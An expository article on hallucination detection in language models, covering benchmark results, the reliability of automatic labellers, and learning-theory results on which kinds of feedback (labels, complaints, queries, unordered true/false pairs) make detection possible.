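# Feedback other than true/false labels for detecting language model hallucinations

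## What must a hallucination detector learn, and what counts as feedback?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or part of a word is likely to come next. The text usually reads well whether or not it is true, and a false statement in a good answer looks much like the statements around it. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. A hallucination detector is a procedure that judges whether a model's statement is a hallucination, or whether its whole output contains any.

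Most detectors have to learn from examples how false statements differ from true ones. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved that in an idealised setting a detector that sees only correct statements usually cannot succeed, while one that also sees false statements labelled as false always can. Experts can supply those labels, but this takes time and money. People more readily give other kinds of feedback, such as saying which of two answers they prefer or fixing a mistake they happen to notice. Whether such feedback could replace the experts' labels depends on what the detector has to learn.

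### False, or only unsupported

Suppose someone asks a model for a short biography of Marie Curie, and it generates three statements: she was born in Warsaw in 1867, she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, and she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921. The first two are true. The third is a hallucination, because she won the chemistry prize in 1911.

That verdict depends on whether the statement matches the world. A user who pastes in an encyclopaedia entry and asks for a summary may care instead about whether the summary matches the entry. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) calls the first property factuality and the second source faithfulness. A summary can have one without the other. If the entry mistakenly gives 1921 and the summary repeats it, the summary is faithful but false. If the entry never mentions a birthplace, "Warsaw" is true but unsupported. *Rethinking Evaluation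 for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) divides failures of faithfulness into intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the source, and extrinsic ones, which nobody could verify from the source. The Curie biography is judged against the world, and "hallucination" here means a false statement unless a source text is involved.

The unit of judgement also varies. A detector can judge the whole biography, judge each claim, or mark the words at fault. Readers can mark the same error differently, with one choosing "1921" and another "in 1921" or the whole clause. Belikova and Rykov studied a set of English answers in which several people had independently marked the errors. In 22.3 per cent of the 6,280 pairs of markings that differed, one person's marking lay inside the other's. A score for marking words and a score for judging whole answers therefore measure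 different skills, and comparing them gives little indication of which detector is better.

Karbasi and colleagues ask whether a model as a whole hallucinates. In their definition, it does if G, the set of everything it can output, contains anything outside K, the set of all true statements. In their example, the even numbers stand for the true statements. A model that outputs the multiples of four then never hallucinates, but one that outputs the multiples of three does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd. By this definition, a model that can output a billion correct statements and a single wrong date hallucinates, but knowing this does not tell a reader of the Curie biography which date to distrust. Working detectors mostly judge one output at a time, so a theorem about G and K needs further argument before it applies to them.

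### Scores, cut-offs and counts

A detector turns an output into numbers, called features, and combines them into a single score that is higher for more suspect outputs. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) runs 16 detectors through the same tests and sorts them by how much access to the model each needs. Some need only text. They collect several answers to the same question and measure how much the answers disagree. If five newly generated biographies date the chemistry prize to 1911, 1911, 1921, 1913 and 1911, the date is suspect. Others use the probabilities the model gave the words it wrote. A third group reads the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes before it produces each word.

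Some of these detectors need training. SAPLMA, for example, is a classifier that takes hidden states as input. Training on statements labeled true or false adjusts its weights until the false statements tend to score higher than the true ones. A disagreement score needs no training, but someone has to choose the cut-off above which the detector calls a statement a hallucination. Someone also has to test whether the finished detector works. Labels can therefore be used in training, in choosing the cut-off and in testing, and feedback that replaces them in one of these steps may be useless in the others.

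The cut-off trades one kind of error for another. Take 1,000 statements, of which 100 are false, and apply two cut-offs to the same scores (the figures are invented):

| Cut-off | Hallucinations caught | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | True statements passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 18 | 882 |

Raising the cut-off removes 72 false alarms but lets 30 more hallucinations through. Which setting is better depends on how serious each kind of error is and on the base rate of hallucinations, meaning their share of all statements, which is 10 per cent here. At the lower cut-off, the detector flags only one in ten true statements, but more than half of its alarms (90 out of 170) are false because true statements are nine times as common as hallucinations.

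Researchers who want to compare detectors without choosing a cut-off usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of hallucinations caught against the share of true statements flagged as the cut-off moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn hallucination scores higher than a randomly drawn true statement, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. For example, suppose two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.6, and three true statements score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The hallucination scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would not change this, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC even when nobody knows where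 to set its cut-off.

Li and colleagues report AUROCs that vary widely with the task. On the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, SAPLMA reached 0.93 when the model had to call software tools correctly and 0.67 when it had to summarise. Asking an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, how confident it was gave an average of 0.58, not far above guessing. More access to that smaller model did not reliably help, since detectors that used its hidden states averaged 0.659 and those that used probabilities averaged 0.665. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, produced all the labels by comparing each answer with reference answers, so these AUROCs measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini and are only as reliable as its labels.

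### What each kind of feedback asks of the giver

A true/false label on the third Curie statement is the single word "false". To give it, someone must notice the date and either know that it is wrong or look it up. A chemist who remembers that Frederick Soddy won the 1921 prize can reject the statement without knowing when Curie won hers. Labelling a statement "true" can take more work, because every part of it has to be correct, including the city and the year.

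In an ordered comparison, a person sees two versions of a text, say one biography with 1911 and one with 1921, and picks the better one. This takes less knowledge, since a sense of which date is more plausible may be enough. It also conveys less information, because the better version can still be false, as when someone correctly ranks 1921 above 1931 as the nearer guess. We also can't tell from the choice why the person made it, and they may simply have liked the prose. An unordered pair consists of two statements, exactly one of which is true, with no indication of which. Anyone can make one by writing down a statement and its negation ("she won it in 1921", "she did not win it in 1921"), without knowing anything about Marie Curie.

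Corrections require the most from the person giving feedback. Someone who changes "1921" to "1911" has to find the error and know the right date. If the correction is right and the editor was fixing a factual error, the detector learns which part was wrong and gets a true statement to compare with the false one. But editors also make changes such as "won" to "received", which are not evidence that the original was false.

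An explanation here means a trace, an annotation that accompanies a true statement step by step, like comments in code. A trace for the corrected date might be "The list of chemistry laureates has Curie under 1911. She had shared the physics prize in 1903, so this was her second." Whoever writes the trace must know the fact and the grounds for it, but never has to find or examine a false statement.

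Without feedback, the detector gets only the model's unmarked biographies and can only look for patterns among them, such as most of them giving 1911. If the model has picked up a common error, most of the biographies will repeat it.

A fallible judge's verdict, such as "false" for the third statement, looks just like a label but may be wrong. The judge may be a hurried annotator, a rule that matches the answer against a stored one, or another language model. The verdict takes little effort to give, but whoever uses it needs some idea of how often the judge errs and on what sort of statement.

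### Why bought labels are a problem too

Labeling hallucinations remains difficult even when there is money to pay annotators. Chen and colleagues collected answers that models had based on retrieved documents, and asked people to label each sentence as supported by the documents, contradicted by them, not mentioned in them, or merely supplementary. The documents behind an answer averaged 9,300 characters and reached 94,000. Even a careful reader can miss a small error in that much text, so the team gathered up to six annotations per sample.

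One way to avoid the expense of labelling answers is to tell a model to write false ones, so that the label is known in advance. However, these falsehoods are unusually easy to detect. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that scored 99.6 per cent on a collection of this sort, but 66 to 69 per cent on collections where the hallucinations arose without instruction. (The score is F1, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations.) The model may also write something true despite the instruction, and that answer is then wrongly labelled "false".

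A more common shortcut is to compare each answer with a short reference answer that comes with the question. Suppose the question is when Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the reference is "1911", and the model answers "1911, for the discovery of radium and polonium". The answer is true, but a labeller that requires the reference to support every claim will mark it as a hallucination, because the reference doesn't mention radium or polonium.

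Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens. They put 300 questions from three standard collections to three small open models, which gave 900 answers. One annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness, checking outside sources when the reference was not enough, and found hallucinations in 401. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed on 271, a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

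The team then gave the same answers to automatic labellers. Language models acted as judges under two instructions: one told them to mark any claim that the reference did not support, the other to mark only claims that contradicted the reference or were false in some specific detail. Two older methods served for comparison. One was a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another (an entailment model), and the other was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. The totals over the three answering models were:

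| Automatic labeller | True answers marked as hallucinations (of 499) | Hallucinations passed as true (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, looking for support | 255 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini, looking for falsehood | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4, looking for support | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, looking for falsehood | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, looking for support | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, looking for falsehood | 54 | 58 |
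| Entailment model | 468 | 6 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off tuned on human labels | 63 | 195 |

GPT-5.4, much the stronger of the two OpenAI models, did worse than GPT-5-mini when instructed to look for support, and rejected three-quarters of the true answers. It followed the instruction more strictly, but the instruction set the wrong criterion. The wording of the criterion matters more than the amount of guidance. When Valjakka and colleagues rewrote the support instruction for GPT-5-mini as a detailed decision tree, agreement with the human labels fell (kappa went from 0.41 to 0.31), while a terse version of the falsehood instruction did almost as well as the long one (0.71 against 0.74). To test whether additional material in the answers was causing the false alarms, they deleted it. The share of true answers rejected under the support instruction fell from 52.9 to 23.2 per cent, so the additional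 material accounts for more than half of these false alarms.

Even with the better instruction, the three large judges in the table disagreed with the annotator on 12 to 14 per cent of answers, while the two people disagreed with each other on just under 10 per cent. The disagreement grew with answer length, from 4 or 5 per cent on the shortest answers to 20 per cent or more on those that hit the length limit. The audit was limited because it used one person's labels as the truth, short questions in English, and small answering models.

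Still, it casts doubt on much published work. Several well-known detectors were scored against labels from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, but Valjakka and colleagues found that the cut-offs that agreed best with their annotator were between 0.03 and 0.07. The labelling errors fall on true answers that offer more than the question asked for, so a detector trained on these labels may learn to flag detail. Chen and colleagues also found that errors that depend on the sample harm detectors considerably more than random errors.

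### Right in the end, or right often enough

Theorems about detectors offer two different kinds of guarantee, and it is easy to read one as the other.

Karbasi and colleagues require the detector to succeed only in the limit. At each step t, the detector receives one more example, makes finitely many queries of the form "can the model output this statement?", and outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if every guess after some step t* is right. There is no bound on t*, and the detector receives no signal when it reaches that step. Similarly, suppose someone draws numbered balls from a bag, putting each one back, and always guesses that the highest number so far is the highest in the bag. Once they have drawn the highest ball, their guess stays right, but they never find out that it is.

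Negative results carry weight because this standard is so generous. If a detector fails even with unlimited time, data and computing power, more of these will not help, although a detector that makes a few errors may still be useful to some people. A positive result means much less in practice, since t* could exceed any amount of data that anyone will ever collect.

The alternative is a bounded error rate from a finite sample. Someone draws n statements at random from a population and obtains trusted labels for them. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw, the detector errs on at most a share α of new statements from the same population. A buyer can write n, δ and α into a contract. The guarantee applies to the average error rate and not to any particular statement, so the detector may always get Curie's chemistry prize wrong, as long as such cases are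 rare enough. It also lapses when the population changes, for instance when a new model replaces the old one or when users turn from biographies to legal questions.

Neither success in the limit nor a bound on the error rate implies the other. A detector succeeds in the limit even if its guesses about a model are wrong for the first billion steps, as long as they are right from then on. A detector that keeps misjudging one statement in fifty can meet an error bound of 2 per cent, but it will never reach a point after which all its verdicts are right.

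## What do true/false labels make possible that correct examples do not?

Karbasi and colleagues describe detection as a game between a detector and an opponent who makes the detector's job as hard as the rules allow. The game uses a numbered list of every possible statement and a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidates, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. Each candidate is a set of statements that in effect describes a possible world. For example, Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911 in one world and in 1921 in another, and everything that depends on the date changes too. One candidate consists of exactly the true statements, but the detector does not know which.

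The opponent picks one candidate as the real set K and any set of statements as G, the model's possible outputs. The opponent then presents true statements one per step, in any order and with repeats allowed, as long as every member of K eventually appears. Here, "correct examples only" means a stream like this, which contains no false statements.

Besides its queries about G, the detector may check whether a statement is in a particular candidate, such as L₇, but not whether it is in K. It gets no feedback on its guesses about the model, and it wins if every guess from some step on is correct. A list of candidates is detectable if a single detector wins on it for every choice of K, every G and every order of the stream.

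### Judging a model is as hard as naming the truth

Mark Gold introduced the stream in 1967 to study whether a learner could work out a language from its sentences alone. Gold's learner has to name K rather than judge a model, and it succeeds if from some step on it always names the right candidate. This is called identification in the limit. It is possible for every finite list of candidates, but *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) recounts Gold's proof that it is impossible in general even for the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

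If a learner sees only correct examples and names a set that lacks some true statement, that statement eventually appears and exposes the mistake. But if the set contains all of K and some falsehoods, no correct example will contradict it. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when a learner can avoid this second mistake. Every candidate L must have a tell-tale set, which is a finite subset of L that is not contained in any smaller candidate inside L. Once the whole tell-tale set has appeared, K cannot be a smaller candidate inside L. The learner can then safely name L, because if L is wrong, a statement that L lacks will eventually appear.

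One example is the list whose candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The number 6 alone is a tell-tale set for the multiples of 6, because any candidate that contains 6 also contains all the multiples of 6. On this list, the learner only has to name the multiples of the smallest number it has seen so far.

Theorem 2.1 of Karbasi and colleagues states that a list is detectable from correct examples exactly when it allows identification, which is equivalent to meeting Angluin's condition. The proof shows how to convert a detection algorithm into an identification algorithm and vice versa.

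An algorithm that identifies K can be used to build a hallucination detector. At step t, the detector gives the algorithm the examples so far and gets back a candidate for K, called L. It then searches the first t statements in the list of all statements for one that is in G but not in L. If it finds one, it outputs "hallucinates", and otherwise "clean". From some step on, L is K. After that, if the model is clean, the search never finds anything. If the model can output a falsehood, the first such falsehood is somewhere in the list, say at position 5,000, and the search finds it at every step from 5,000 on, as long as L is already K.

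The other direction is less obvious because the detector only judges models, and the learner must use it to identify K. The learner does this by treating each candidate as a model. If a candidate L contains all of K and some falsehoods, then a model that outputs exactly L hallucinates, and a working detector must eventually report this. The learner can answer the detector's queries about this imaginary model by checking L. At step t, the learner takes the first t candidates, discards those that lack a statement already seen in the stream, and runs a copy of the detector on each of the others. It outputs the lowest-numbered candidate for which the detector reports no hallucination. Only finitely many candidates come before K in the list. The stream eventually rules out each one that lacks a true statement, and the detector eventually rules out each one that contains all of K and some falsehoods.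 K passes both tests from some step on, so the learner eventually outputs K at every step.

This half of the proof relies on requiring the detector to handle every possible G, including models that reproduce an entire false world. A detector built only for realistic models might avoid the proof's conclusion, but that depends on which models count as realistic, because for some lists one very simple G is enough to make every detector fail.

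### A list on which every detector fails

Let the candidates for the set of true outputs be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive integers. The model can output every positive integer, so it hallucinates unless all of them are true.

Suppose some detector wins on this list. The opponent starts by showing 1 repeatedly. This is a legitimate stream for {1}, so the detector must at some point answer "hallucinates". Once it does, the opponent shows 2 repeatedly. The whole stream is now legitimate for {1, 2}, so the detector must later answer "hallucinates" again. The opponent continues in the same way with 3, then 4, and so on forever. Every positive integer eventually appears, so K is the set of all positive integers and the model does not hallucinate. But the detector has answered "hallucinates" infinitely many times, so it never settled on the right answer.

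The set of all positive integers is the candidate that fails Angluin's condition. It has no tell-tale set, because any finite collection of positive integers with largest member m also fits inside the smaller candidate {1, ..., m}.

Infinite candidates cause the same problem as finite ones. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) uses a list whose candidates are all positive integers except 1, all positive integers except 2, and so on. Whichever candidate is correct, exactly one statement is false. The learner can name the candidate that leaves out the smallest number it has not yet seen, and it will eventually be right. Adding the set of all positive integers as a candidate, so that possibly nothing is false, makes the list undetectable. That set has no tell-tale set, because any finite collection of its numbers is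 also contained in a candidate that leaves out some other number.

Learning to produce true statements from correct examples alone is easier than learning to check them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every list of infinite candidates, an algorithm that sees only correct examples can, from some step on, output only new true statements. So on the list with at most one false statement, a model can learn to avoid falsehood, although no detector can learn to judge an arbitrary model. The generator has this advantage because it chooses what to output and can restrict itself to ever narrower parts of K while K is still uncertain, whereas the detector has to judge whatever G the opponent picked.

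### One false label is enough

Now suppose the stream shows every statement, each labelled true or false. Every list is then detectable (Karbasi and colleagues, Theorem 2.3).

In the proof, the detector answers "clean" until a statement in G arrives with the label "false", and answers "hallucinates" from then on. If the model is clean, no such statement exists and the detector is right from the start. If the model can output a falsehood, that falsehood arrives with its label at some step, and the detector is right from then on. For the list on which every detector above failed, if K is {1, ..., 10}, this detector becomes right as soon as 11 or any larger number arrives with the label "false".

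The rule has to ignore true statements that the model never outputs. Suppose the true statements are the even numbers and the model outputs only the multiples of four. Then 2 is labeled "true" but is not in G. A detector that counted every mismatch between G and the labels as a hallucination would wrongly report that this model hallucinates.

The proof uses much less information than the theorem provides. The consequences that follow are deductions from the proof, not theorems in the paper. The detector's rule doesn't use "true" labels or labels on falsehoods that the model cannot output. It doesn't use the candidates either, so the detector doesn't need to know what the possible worlds are. It needs only complaints, meaning reports of the model's false outputs. If people eventually complain about every false output and never about a true one, a detector that waits for the first complaint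 succeeds on every list of candidates. Even one accurate complaint about each hallucinating model would be enough.

Complaining about a false statement also usually takes less work than confirming a true one, and the verdict in Theorem 2.3 doesn't require any confirmations.

A verdict of "hallucinates" is final because a label has shown that the model can output a false statement, but "clean" is always provisional because the next label may reveal one. Even if the numbers 1 to 1,000,000 are all labeled true, the real set could contain only those numbers, and everything else the model can output would then be false.

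### Missing complaints and wrong labels

Both conditions on the complaints, completeness and accuracy, are necessary. Suppose the candidates are K and K plus one further statement x, and the model can output everything in the larger set. The model hallucinates if x is false and does not if x is true. Let x be a convincing claim that nobody would complain about even if it were false. A detector that relies only on complaints then receives none in either case, so it cannot give the different verdicts that the two cases require.

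Correct examples would help here, because the detector could answer "hallucinates" until x appeared among them and "clean" afterwards. But they cannot always make up for missing complaints. If nobody ever complains about a number in any of the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, ..., the detector has only correct examples to use, and it fails.

A wrong label does more damage. With the same two candidates and the same model, a detector could receive a fully labelled stream in which only the label on x is wrong. If x is false but labelled "true", this stream is identical to a correctly labelled stream from the world in which x is true. Any detector must therefore give the same answers in both worlds, although the right answer is "hallucinates" when x is false and "clean" when x is true. One wrong label among infinitely many correct ones is enough to make any detector fail in at least one of these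 worlds, if that label stays wrong whenever x appears. This too is a deduction from the set-up, and it holds even with two candidates, the fewest that leave anything to learn.

It depends on the two worlds differing in only one statement. Suppose instead that any two candidates disagree on infinitely many statements and that only finitely many labels are wrong. A learner can then give each candidate a penalty equal to its number in the list plus the number of labels it contradicts, and choose the candidate with the smallest penalty. K's penalty stops growing once all the wrong labels have appeared. Candidates far enough down the list always have a larger penalty than K, and each of the finitely many others contradicts more and more labels until its penalty exceeds K's. The learner therefore identifies K, and by the argument for Theorem 2.1 a detector can use its answer to judge any G.

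Facts about the world look more like this second case. The truth of countless sentences about Curie, the chemistry prize and the other laureates depends on whether she won the prize in 1911. Accidentally mislabeling one of these sentences does little harm, because the correct labels on the others outweigh it. An annotator who believes she won it in 1921 does more harm, because they will mislabel every sentence that depends on the date.

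A single false example can also be enough to make a generator fail. In *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) constructed a collection of candidates from which an algorithm can learn to output only true statements, but not if the opponent may include one false statement in the examples. Learning theorists have long looked for kinds of error that a learner can tolerate. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) traces this work back through Jain, who in 1994 allowed infinitely many errors but limited their density, and through Mukouchi and Sato, who in 2003 required every wrong example to be within a fixed distance of a correct one.

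### Labels on request

A detector that receives labels in the opponent's order may wait a long time for a useful one. Suppose it can instead choose a statement at each step and ask an expert whether it is true, which learning theorists call a membership query. Gold's game does not allow such queries. Bai and colleagues proved that with one query per step, a learner can identify K on every countable list, meaning every list whose candidates can be numbered. The learner asks about statement 1, statement 2, statement 3 and so on, and names the lowest-numbered candidate that agrees with everything it has been told. Each candidate before K in the list differs from K on some statement, and the opponent cannot change how many steps the learner takes to reach that statement.

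An even simpler method works for detection. The detector asks the expert about the statements in order and answers "hallucinates" as soon as the expert rejects one that is in G. If the model's earliest falsehood is the 5,000th statement, the detector finds it by step 5,000, regardless of the order of the correct examples.

A limited number of queries helps far less. Bai and colleagues also proved that if an algorithm can learn to generate true statements with a fixed number of queries, another can do it with none. The second algorithm imitates the first and supplies the expert's answers itself, answering "true" if a statement has already appeared among the correct examples and "false" if it hasn't. At every step it restarts the imitation with its updated answers. With a fixed number of queries, there are only finitely many patterns of answers, and the proof shows that the algorithm never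 returns to a pattern it has left, so the answers eventually stop changing. From then on they must all be right, because a true statement answered "false" would later appear among the examples and change the pattern.

This argument doesn't depend on what the algorithm outputs, so it also applies to a detector's verdicts, although Bai and colleagues state it only for generation. On the list {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, ... together with the set of all positive integers, a detector that sees correct examples and can also request labels for a million items of its choice does no better in the limit than one that can request none. A single complaint would have been enough for it to succeed.

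The difference comes from who chooses the statement. A person who complains has already found a falsehood, whereas the detector has to guess where one might be, and the opponent can always put the first false number beyond the ones the detector asks about. A developer with a fixed budget for labels would prefer to spend it on outputs that users have flagged, provided that users do flag hallucinations when they see them.

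Even with unlimited queries, an algorithm cannot always know when it has finished. Mansouri and colleagues studied certifiable generation, in which a generator must eventually announce, correctly, that all its later outputs will be true. The announcement is justified only if those outputs belong to every candidate that is still possible. In the earlier example, exactly one positive integer is false. Correct examples never reveal which one, because any number that has not yet appeared could be false, so no generator can make the announcement from them alone. A generator with queries can ask about each number in turn, and once the expert says "false", it knows that all the rest are true. For some other lists, however, Mansouri and colleagues showed that no generator can make the announcement even with queries, although a learner can identify K from correct examples alone.

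### What the game leaves out

The most obvious omission is time. *Language Generation* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of examples needed for success in the limit can depend arbitrarily on the real set and the order of the examples, so there is no meaningful figure for how many a learner needs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare two candidate sets, all strings and the strings of even length, and a similar example works with numbers. Let K be either all positive integers or only the even ones, and let the model output every positive integer. The opponent can show even numbers for a billion steps, and the evidence up to then is the same in both cases. A fully labelled stream is no quicker, because the even numbers are labelled "true" either way, but one query about the number 1 would show which set is K.

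One could count wrong answers instead of waiting time. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) showed in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* that a generator with a finite list of candidates can limit its total number of false outputs to the base-2 logarithm of the list's length, rounded down. For 1,000 candidates the limit is nine, however late the last false output occurs. Detectors have no such limit, because as long as the opponent shows only even numbers, every verdict is right in one of the two worlds and wrong in the other. In at least one of those worlds, half or more of the verdicts are therefore wrong, however long the opponent continues.

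Unrestricted access to G is also a large assumption. A language model gives almost any string of words some probability. If "can output" means "with any probability at all", G contains nearly every statement and every model hallucinates. Someone would have to set a minimum probability, and checking a claim against it is not simple, because a developer can compute the probability of one exact sentence but not easily that of every way of wording the same claim. Complaints avoid this problem because they are about outputs the model has already produced.

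The absence of prompts matters less. Whether an answer is true can depend on the question the user asked, but the question and answer together can count as a single statement, and both theorems then apply without any change to their proofs.

It is harder to say how the theorems apply to detectors that judge one output at a time. If the detector has to judge only a single fixed statement, success in the limit is trivial. It can answer "false" until the statement appears among the correct examples and "true" from then on, which works on every list. But such a detector is not useful, since it recognises only statements it has already seen. If the detector has to judge an endless series of new outputs, success is again impossible for some lists. On the list {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, ... with all positive integers, the opponent can always ask about the number after the largest one shown so far,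 wait for the detector to call it false, and then show it as a correct example. The negative result therefore extends to detectors that judge a series of outputs one at a time, but only if they must eventually stop making errors altogether, so it does not cover a detector that may go on making occasional errors.

Karbasi and colleagues also suggest that a detector might at least be able to recognise when the density of hallucinations, roughly their share of the model's outputs, exceeds some threshold. This relaxation helps where at most one positive integer is false, because the density is then always zero and the detector can always answer "below the threshold". On the list {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, ..., it does not help. The density is 1 if K is {1, ..., 10}, since only ten of the model's infinitely many outputs are true, and 0 if K is the set of all positive integers. The opponent's strategy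 still works on this list, so a detector given only correct examples cannot even tell a model that is nearly always wrong from one that is never wrong.

The closest published results on density concern producing statements rather than checking them. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows a generator to keep making errors forever, as long as their share of all steps stays within a limit. For every limit above zero, the paper constructs a collection of candidates on which a generator can meet that limit but no lower one. These collections have too many members to put in a numbered list. The detection game uses collections that can be listed, and on those a generator can stop making errors altogether.

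### The question that Karbasi and colleagues left open

Karbasi and colleagues say their theorems explain why expert feedback matters so much in practice, and they give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. In that method, people typically compare a model's answers and say which they prefer, and developers then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. But the proof of Theorem 2.3 requires someone to mark a particular statement as false, and a person who prefers one biography of Marie Curie to another has not marked anything in either as false. The theorem therefore supports the use of true/false labels, but it supports the use of preferences only if they carry the same information.

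Karbasi and colleagues do not know how many false examples reliable detection requires, which depends on the acceptable error rate, or whether detection remains possible when some of those examples are mislabeled. They also leave open whether any feedback other than explicit labels can make detection possible. Others have since tried new kinds of feedback in Gold's game, including pairs of statements in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) and annotations on true statements in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026).

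## What can be proved from pairs in which one statement is true and one false?

In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Xiaoyu Li and three colleagues replace the correct examples in Gold's game with unordered pairs of one true and one false statement, so the learner isn't told which is which. The opponent shows one pair at each step. Pairs may repeat, and every true statement must eventually appear in one, but the opponent may leave out any number of false statements. The learner still has to name K, the set of true statements. K can't be empty or contain every statement, because then no such pair would exist.

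People who sort data into groups have long collected such pairs when asking for a label on each item would be too sensitive or too expensive, and the idea did not originate in learning theory.

### How one pair can fit two worlds

A pair fits a candidate if the candidate contains exactly one of its two statements. The learner can discard every candidate that some pair does not fit, so the opponent looks for pairs that fit both K and a rival. Let A be the multiples of 2 and B the multiples of 3. Together they sort the positive integers into four cells:

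| | In B | Not in B |
|---|---|---|
| **In A** | 6, 12, 18, ... | 2, 4, 8, ... |
| **Not in A** | 3, 9, 15, ... | 1, 5, 7, ... |

The number 6 is in both candidates, so a pair containing 6 fits both only if its other number is outside both A and B, in the bottom right cell. The number 2 is in A but not B, so its partner must be in B but not A, in the bottom left cell. A pair therefore fits both candidates only if its two statements come from diagonally opposite cells. Any other pair rules out at least one candidate. For example, {1, 2} fits A but not B, which contains neither number, and {3, 6} fits A but not B, which contains both.

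If the true statements are the multiples of 2, the opponent can forever avoid pairs that distinguish them from the multiples of 3. It can pair 6, 12, 18 and so on with odd numbers that are not multiples of 3, and 2, 4, 8 and so on with odd multiples of 3, using every odd number. The stream then also shows every multiple of 3, so it is valid for both candidates, and no learner can be right about both. With correct examples instead of pairs, the learner could have ruled out the multiples of 3 as soon as 2 appeared.

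### The exact condition

This strategy fails when some true statement has no suitable partner because the opposite cell is empty. That can happen in two ways.

In the first, A and B together cover everything, so the "neither" cell is empty. Suppose A is the real set and x is in both candidates. The opponent has to show x beside a falsehood, but every falsehood lies in B. B therefore contains both statements in the pair, so it cannot be the real set. This works only if A and B overlap. If A is the even numbers and B the odd numbers, no such x exists, and the stream {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, ... fits both candidates forever. Guessing which number in each pair is the true one does not help, because any guess that is right for one candidate is wrong for the other.

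In the second case, one candidate lies inside the other, say B inside A. If A is real, some true statement is in A but not in B. Its false partner is outside A and therefore outside B, so the pair rules B out. But if B is real, the opponent can show only pairs that also fit A, and A is never ruled out. Learning from correct examples has the same weakness, and the remedy is again a tell-tale set.

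Xiaoyu Li and colleagues proved that a learner can identify K from unordered pairs if and only if the list of candidates meets Angluin's condition and, whenever neither of two candidates contains the other, the two overlap and together cover everything.

The learner that achieves this names the lowest-numbered candidate that fits every pair so far and whose whole tell-tale set has appeared. This is safe even though some of the statements that appear are false. Suppose a candidate L contains all of K and some falsehoods. L's tell-tale set must include a statement outside K, because otherwise K would be a smaller candidate containing the whole tell-tale set. That statement is false, so the opponent can only show it beside a true one. L contains both statements, so the pair rules L out by the time its tell-tale set is complete.

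Every list that allows identification from unordered pairs therefore also allows it from correct examples, but the list made up of the even numbers and the odd numbers allows it only from correct examples. Not knowing which statement in each pair is true can even prevent a model from learning to produce true statements, which is always possible from correct examples when every candidate is infinite. The stream {1, 2}, {3, 4}, ... fits both the even and the odd numbers, so any number the model outputs is false under one of them. For finite lists, the paper shows that learning to produce true statements is possible exactly when no group of candidates can fit the same stream while having only finitely many statements in common.

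### From naming the truth to judging a model

These theorems are about naming K. One can extend them to detection by adapting the two reductions of Karbasi and colleagues, but neither paper makes this deduction.

The proof that a detector can be built from an identification algorithm also works for pairs. The detector uses only the algorithm's current candidate, regardless of whether the algorithm learned from single examples or from pairs.

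For the other direction, suppose a detector works from unordered pairs. The learner again tests the candidates as though they were models and names the first one that the detector clears, but it now discards any candidate that is inconsistent with a pair it has seen. The detector eventually rejects every candidate that contains a false statement, which leaves K and the candidates inside it. Let L be a smaller candidate inside K, and let x be a true statement missing from L. When x appears, its partner is false, so L contains neither statement and the learner discards L. K is consistent with every pair, and the detector eventually clears it for good, so from some step on the learner names K.

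Detection from unordered pairs is therefore possible on exactly the lists that allow identification from such pairs. It fails, for example, when the candidates are the set of even numbers and the set of odd numbers. A model that outputs only even numbers is always right if the correct set is the even numbers and always wrong if it is the odd numbers, but the detector receives the same stream in both cases.

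### Why two biographies are hard to tell apart

Realistic candidates rarely meet the condition. For example, Marie Curie might have won the chemistry prize in 1911 in one candidate world and in 1921 in another. Each world contains truths that the other lacks, so the condition requires every statement to be true in at least one of them. But "she won it in 1850" is false in both. The opponent can pair that statement with every truth the two worlds share, such as her birth in Warsaw, and pair each truth found only in the 1911 world with one found only in the 1921 world. These pairs fit both worlds, so no detector can decide from them whether a model that outputs "she won it in 1921" hallucinates.

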